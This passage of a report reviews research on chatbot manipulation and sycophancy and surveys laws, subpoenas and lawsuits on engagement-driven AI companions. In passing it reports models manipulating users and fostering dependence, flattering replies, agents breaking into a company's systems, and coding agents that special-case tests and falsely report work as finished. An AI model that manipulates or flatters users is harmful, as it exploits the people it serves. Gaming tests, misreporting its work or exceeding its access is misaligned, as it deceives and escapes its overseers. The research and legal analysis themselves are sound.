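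These scores indicate whether a model will manipulate someone when its instructions encourage it to, not how often it does so in ordinary use. The prompt for each tested model listed the user's weaknesses, gave the model a hidden target and asked it to plan how to reach the target. A company could write similar instructions. When Yue and colleagues told DeepSeek-V3.2 to respect the user's autonomy, its score for encouraging dependence fell by 1.41 points. When they told it to pursue aims such as prolonging the conversation or making the user more dependent, the score rose by 0.70. GPT-5.4's simulated users were about equally able to resist influence under either instruction.

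The judge had instructions to find as many strategies as possible and not to give zeros lightly, which probably inflated the totals. Its scores correlated at 0.459 with those of human annotators, so the two shared only about a fifth of their variation. Yue and colleagues also report a correlation of −0.89 between manipulation and the simulated user's resistance, but the same model judged both from the same conversation.

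### When tact counts as flattery

Tests for sycophancy can penalise good replies. Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, studied tests that count validation, positivity and indirectness as signs of "social sycophancy". People also use these to disagree tactfully, acknowledging another person's view while still telling them they are wrong. Psychologists call this conversational receptiveness.

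Isley and colleagues used Reddit posts by people who ask whether they behaved badly, and found a correlation of 0.64 between a reply's sycophancy score and its receptiveness. They then had a model rewrite human replies to be more receptive while keeping the verdict that the person was in the wrong. The rewrites kept that verdict in 97.9% of cases, but their sycophancy scores rose sharply. A company that trained its chatbot to score low on these sycophancy tests could therefore make it blunter without making its judgement more independent.

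In an experiment with 200 people, participants rated the receptive versions of human replies 1.5 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also thought the person asking would be more likely to listen to these versions. The gain was only 0.13 points for model-written replies, which were already fairly receptive. Approval is weak evidence of quality because people like being flattered so much. But both versions of a reply contained the same verdict, and participants who agreed with that verdict also preferred the receptive version. The experiment did not test whether anyone acted on the advice.

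Isley and colleagues propose measuring deference directly by showing a model the same story twice, once from the user's point of view and once as a neutral account of a third person. A case scores 1 if the model is more lenient towards the user, 0 if it is harsher and 0.5 if its verdict is the same. An average of 0.5 means the model does not favour the user overall. If a model is more lenient in 12 cases out of 100 and gives the same verdict in the other 88, it scores 0.12 + 0.44 = 0.56.

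They then tried to make two models more receptive, either by telling them to be receptive or by having them reach a verdict before rewriting the reply.

| Model | Unchanged | Told to be receptive | Verdict first, then rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Telling the models to be receptive also made them favour the user. Their judgement stayed nearly unchanged when the verdict was settled before the reply was rewritten, but generating each reply twice takes more time and computing power.

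The near-neutral scores of the unchanged models seem to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that models often withheld criticism from users. This may be partly because Li and colleagues looked at cases in which a model had condemned the third person, so its verdict on the user could only stay the same or become milder, while Isley and colleagues counted changes in both directions. Isley and colleagues' test covers only one kind of pressure, though, so a model could pass it and still give in when a user argues back.

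### Who decides what is good for a user?

In many of these remedies, a company overrides what people choose in the moment, which critics call paternalism. An adult who enjoys talking to a warm chatbot for three hours may not want a reminder, a colder chatbot or a coach. The company's idea of well-being may also be wrong or self-serving.

One reply is that people often disagree with their own impulses, like the party guest with the crisps in Kleinberg and colleagues' example. Helping people do what they would choose on reflection is different from imposing someone else's values on them. Engagement training favours the impulsive choice, so it isn't neutral either.

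This reply depends on knowing what people would choose on reflection. Surveys give a rough idea, but a company can choose questions that yield the answers it wants. A system can also change people's considered views, as it does in Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob, who comes to believe conspiracy theories. Relying on people's earlier views instead, as the safe-shift method can, would hold them to preferences they might outgrow.

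Anderson and colleagues would let people choose the well-being mode, see a short reason whenever it goes against their choice, and overrule it or switch it off. They admit that defaults and labels would still steer people. The Meta test suggests how strongly, and also that few people would choose the mode unprompted. A reasonable compromise would be to ask every new user of a companion app to choose a daily limit or no limit, and to delay any later increase until the next day. Users would then set their own limits but couldn't raise them at the end of a long conversation just to keep talking.

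## What do laws and courts require of engagement-driven AI?

From July 2027, California will require companion chatbots to end a child's session after one hour and allow no more than two hours a day, unless a parent changes the settings. American chatbot laws already in force require much less, mainly that companies tell users they are talking to a machine and have a plan for responding when someone mentions suicide. Even the new rules mostly regulate how a chatbot behaves, and only a few clauses concern what its developer may train it to maximise.

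### Notices and crisis plans

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025 (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702*, 2025). *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires companies that offer a companion to have a protocol to "take reasonable efforts for detecting and addressing suicidal ideation". Companies must also tell users that they are not communicating with a human. *Notifications* (New York State Senate, 2025) requires this notice at the start of a conversation, though no more than once a day, and at least every three hours while the conversation continues.

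California's SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), has applied since January 2026. It covers systems "capable of meeting a user's social needs" that can sustain a relationship over several conversations. Companies must have a crisis protocol and must notify users that the chatbot is AI whenever a reasonable person would take it for a human. If a company knows that a user is a minor, it must remind them every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

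Neither law changes which behaviours raise a chatbot's score. A three-hour reminder misses people who make many short visits. Telling people they are talking to an AI may not prevent attachment, since participants in Kirk and colleagues' trial knew this and still became more attached to the warmer versions.

An earlier version of SB 243, which the California State Assembly analysed in July 2025, required companies to take reasonable steps to stop a chatbot from "encouraging increased engagement, usage, or response rates". It also targeted rewards given at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, and required regular outside audits. Technology trade groups opposed the bill, and the enacted law contains none of these provisions.

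### What three states will require for minors

In 2026 Connecticut, California and New York each passed a law restricting how chatbots may treat under-18s. Connecticut's SB 5 dates from 27 May, according to the law firm Hunton (2026). Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 1119 on 10 September, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's S9051-B on 28 October. As of early December, none of the chatbot restrictions has taken effect.

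| | California | New York | Connecticut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time limits for minors | One hour per session and two per day by default | None | Tools for managing screen time |
| Flattery and attachment | No excessive praise, romantic interest or encouragement to rely on the chatbot emotionally | No flattery, and no suggestion of a personal relationship | No romance or fostering of "inappropriate emotional dependence" |
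| Optimising for engagement | No specific clause | Must not override safety guardrails | Must not disregard minors' safeguards |
| Who can sue | Public prosecutors, harmed children and their parents | Attorney general | Attorney general |

The California law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires "reasonable measures" against fourteen kinds of behaviour. One is discouraging a child from taking breaks or "suggesting the child needs to return frequently", which covers the guilt-inducing goodbyes some companion apps use. Companies must also turn off push notifications and the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations by default. The two-hour daily limit applies separately to each company's chatbots, so a child who reaches it could move to another company's.

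New York will bar chatbots from using what a minor told them about their health or personal life in a previous session or more than twelve hours earlier. Limits on memory could make it harder to target manipulation but would not prevent it, because the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations could identify some susceptible users even without a profile.

These laws will affect adults too. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) allows the restricted features only if a company has checked that a user is not a minor, so an adult who refuses an age check will get the children's version. California lets companies either determine users' ages or give most of the protections to everyone.

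Minors in California appear to face a gap in the first half of 2027, when they will have fewer protections under SB 243 and SB 1119 than they have now. SB 1119 deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors, including the three-hour break reminder, but its replacement duties do not begin until 1 July. It does not delay the deletion, so the deletion should take effect on 1 January, as California statutes normally do. The crisis protocol and the notice for people who might be misled will remain.

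New York's start date may also change. Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) notes that one news report gave the date as 1 June 2027 instead of 1 January, and that the governor's approval memo may alter the date in the bill.

### Addictive features in feeds

Laws on social media more often name particular features. Under California's AB 1709, signed on the same day as SB 1119, platforms must either remove "addictive" tools such as infinite scroll and autoplay for under-16s or bar those users, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026). From January 2028, Connecticut will limit minors to one hour a day of personalised recommendations unless a parent changes the setting. It will also require platforms to get a parent's consent before offering minors these recommendations.

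In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce systemic risks from their design. In February 2026 the European Commission preliminarily found that TikTok had breached the act through its infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommender. TikTok can contest this finding before the Commission makes a final decision. The Commission has also been preparing a Digital Fairness Act that would address addictive design more widely, but it is not yet law. In the United States, Congress has not passed the Addictive Design Act, a bill from July 2026.

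Bans on features such as autoplay are fairly easy to enforce because anyone can check whether a video plays automatically. But a platform that removes autoplay can still rank posts by predicted engagement, and its ranking software will favour posts that hold attention in other ways.

### Does any rule reach the training objective?

Connecticut comes closest in the United States to regulating engagement optimisation itself. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* (2026), its law prohibits "optimizing user engagement in any manner that disregards" the safeguards for minors. Because optimising is something the company does, the ban could cover how it weights rewards or chooses which model to launch.

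New York's clause covers design features that "generate outputs that optimize user engagement that supersede" the chatbot's safety guardrails. Because the clause concerns the chatbot's replies, a prosecutor would need to find conversations that violate it. The guardrails in question are the chatbot's own, which the company may have written, so if a company has few guardrails, there are few that outputs optimized for engagement could override.

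Under either clause, a company may train a chatbot for engagement as long as the safeguards work. For example, an assistant that takes ten messages to solve a problem it could have solved in four would probably not break either law.

The EU's AI Act also protects adults. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Regulators don't have to prove that the company intended the distortion, because the effect is enough. It is less clear whether a technique counts as purposeful if a chatbot learned it from users' ratings without anyone asking for it. The harm requirement would exclude most ordinary padding and flattery.

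In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules for human-like AI that address the objective more directly. They would bar companies from designing these services with the goal of replacing social contact or making users dependent. A company could still create dependence without having that goal, by launching whichever version people return to most.

### How could a regulator check?

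A regulator would need documents from an AI company before it could show that the company's pursuit of engagement broke the law. On 12 June 2026 New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI for material on subjects including advertising, user engagement and retention, and its deep learning models, according to a single unnamed source in Reuters' *OpenAI under investigation by group of state attorneys general, source says* (2026). The attorney general was acting for 42 states, according to *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026). In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission had ordered OpenAI, Meta, Character.AI and four other companies to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test their chatbots for harm. Neither the subpoena nor the orders are findings that anyone broke the law.

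If a regulator could run a company's reward model, it could test the training signal directly. For example, it could take 1,000 replies and add one undeserved compliment to a copy of each. If the reward model scored the flattering copy higher in 800 of the pairs, training with that model would probably push the chatbot towards flattery, whatever the company's stated objective. A similar test would have shown that Meta's heart-based reward model gave higher scores to replies that said goodbye.

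That test would miss a company's choice of which model to release, such as OpenAI's reported choice of the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025. To detect a choice made for engagement, a regulator would need every candidate model's results and the company's reasons for choosing one. The regulator would also need a definition of engagement that covers return visits and thumbs-up ratings as well as time spent.

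California's new audits could give outsiders some of this access. Auditors will be able to see all documentation reasonably necessary for their work, and companies must keep it while the chatbot is in use and for five years afterwards. But the auditors must check compliance with SB 1119, which doesn't mention the training objective, so they may never ask about reward weights. The first audits are not due until 2029, and companies with revenue under $500 million, which probably include most makers of specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

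Under New York's law, the attorney general can ask a court to order the destruction of unlawfully obtained data "and any algorithm trained in such data". This remedy wouldn't apply to a model trained for engagement on lawfully obtained data.

### Defective products and misleading promises

People harmed by an app have found it hard to sue in the United States because the Constitution protects speech and a federal law, Section 230, shields websites from liability for what their users post. Lawyers have therefore argued that the app's design is defective, as they would for a car with bad brakes. In many states, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk and that the defect caused the injury. Section 230 probably gives chatbot companies less protection than it gives social networks, because a chatbot writes its own replies.

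In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed a mother's product liability claims against Character.AI to proceed to the extent that they concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it expressed. Her son had died by suicide after long conversations with one of the app's characters. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle that case and several others, so no jury in those cases decided whether a design that encourages attachment is defective.

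Social media cases have gone further. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in how they designed their platforms. A New Mexico jury found that Meta broke the state's consumer protection law, which doesn't require proof of a defective product. Meta then reached a settlement in August that *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) calls a landmark.

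State attorneys general are now bringing similar claims against chatbot companies. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes Kentucky's case against Character.AI as the first state action against an AI chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on 1 June, alleging that they marketed ChatGPT to the public, including children, while concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026). PPC Land reports that the complaint cites LinkedIn advertisements assuring parents that ChatGPT had "always-on teen safety protections".

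On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia also sued OpenAI. They filed separately but share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical. They mainly allege that OpenAI claimed its products were safe when they were harmful, and also that it collected children's data without proper consent. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users, raise engagement and build dependency. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI's account of the April 2025 update supports the claim that a model was sycophantic, but not the claim that the company made it so to cause dependency.

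A state that sues a company over misleading statements may need to show only that the statements were likely to mislead people, whereas a family with a product liability claim must show that the product's design caused a particular injury. Such state lawsuits could also give legal force to voluntary promises. If internal documents showed that OpenAI had chosen models by how much time users spent on them after promising not to, a state could argue that the promise was deceptive. However, companies may respond by promising less.

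### The case for a duty of care

A list of banned behaviours will always be incomplete, because training can produce new ways to raise a score. A duty of care would instead require companies to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm, however it arises. SB 1119 contains a limited version of this duty for children. Before releasing a new or substantially changed companion, a company must assess the risks to children and "reasonably mitigate" any it finds.

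A classic test of reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who wrote in 1947 that a failure to take a precaution is negligent when

B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent and L is the size of that harm. Suppose a less clingy chatbot would cost a company $3 million a year in lost revenue. If it prevented eight serious injuries a year, each valued at $1 million, the company would be negligent not to make the change. If it prevented only two, the company would not be.

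Most of the figures a court would need don't exist. Kirk and colleagues' trial suggests that a less personal chatbot is a workable alternative design, but it found no average effect on emotional health, so it is little help in estimating P × L (the probability of harm multiplied by its severity). A duty of care could improve the evidence by making companies look for harm, but the risk of being sued over what they find also gives them a reason not to look very hard.

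### Objections

New York's bans on flattery and personal opinions restrict speech, and some of their terms are vague. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum asks "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins" (quoted in Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). For example, a teenager who asks which of two essay openings is better wants an answer that sounds like an opinion. The law doesn't define flattery, and Isley and colleagues found that some tests for sycophancy penalise tact. California's narrower ban on praise "disproportionate to the context" leaves more room for ordinary encouragement.

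Courts have already blocked similar rules for social media. The Future of Privacy Forum notes recent injunctions against a time limit for minors in Virginia and health warnings in Colorado. An industry group had challenged both on free-speech grounds. California's two-hour limit for chatbots may face the same challenge. Its supporters could reply that a default time limit doesn't depend on what anyone says, and that a parent can lift it.

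Age checks create privacy risks. To protect children, a company has to learn something about every user's age, and some adults who confide in a chatbot don't want the company to know who they are. New York tries to reduce this risk by requiring companies to delete age data immediately and to offer at least one method that either doesn't rely on government identification or keeps the user anonymous to the company.

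Restrictions can also remove benefits. In 2025 Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion that was foreseeably capable of certain harmful behaviours, according to the California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025). He thought the bill might lead to a total ban on these products for minors. In May 2026 the Business Council similarly objected, in *AI Chatbot Features Unsafe for Minors* (2026), that an earlier version of New York's law would cut minors off from educational and research tools. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, thinks AB 1709 defines addictive features so broadly that it will effectively ban under-16s from social media, according to Lecher. OpenAI, however, supported SB 1119 and said that it preserved access to useful AI tools.

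Companies also object to following different rules in each state. California will rely largely on age signals from app stores and operating systems, while Connecticut's protections apply when a company "knows or has reason to believe" that a user is under 18. President Trump has issued an executive order to discourage burdensome state AI laws, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) observes that states have continued to pass them. One national standard would be simpler. Without one, companies may apply the strictest state's rules everywhere, or withdraw some features from minors altogether.

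### Agents rewarded for finishing tasks

Companion laws were not written for agents that cheat on tests or break into other companies' computers. SB 243 excludes bots used only for customer service, productivity or technical assistance. Connecticut excludes narrow tools for a particular task, unless their main function is to discuss mental health. New York exempts research and technical tools only if they cannot respond on other topics, so its law probably covers a general assistant that also writes code. But none of the law's twelve categories of unsafe features includes rewriting the tests used to grade the assistant's work.

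The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and mitigate systemic risks, and the voluntary code that helps them comply lists loss of control as one of those risks. This requirement could cover an agent that escapes its limits, but it doesn't specify how developers should score agents' work.

American officials have relied on general powers instead. The eight states' complaints cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face break-in, and Iowa brings a separate claim over the company's testing of autonomous agents. In a letter that is not a court order, a coalition of attorneys general has also demanded that OpenAI preserve its records and stop the testing that led to the breach until it can show that it can test safely, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From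 OpenAI*.

Consumer protection law might also apply to less dramatic failures. The eight states allege that OpenAI falsely presents ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable". A state could make the same argument against a company that advertised a coding agent that way while knowing that the agent often special-cased tests and reported the work as finished. The state would have to show that the advertising misled customers, which may be easier than showing what the agent had learned or why.
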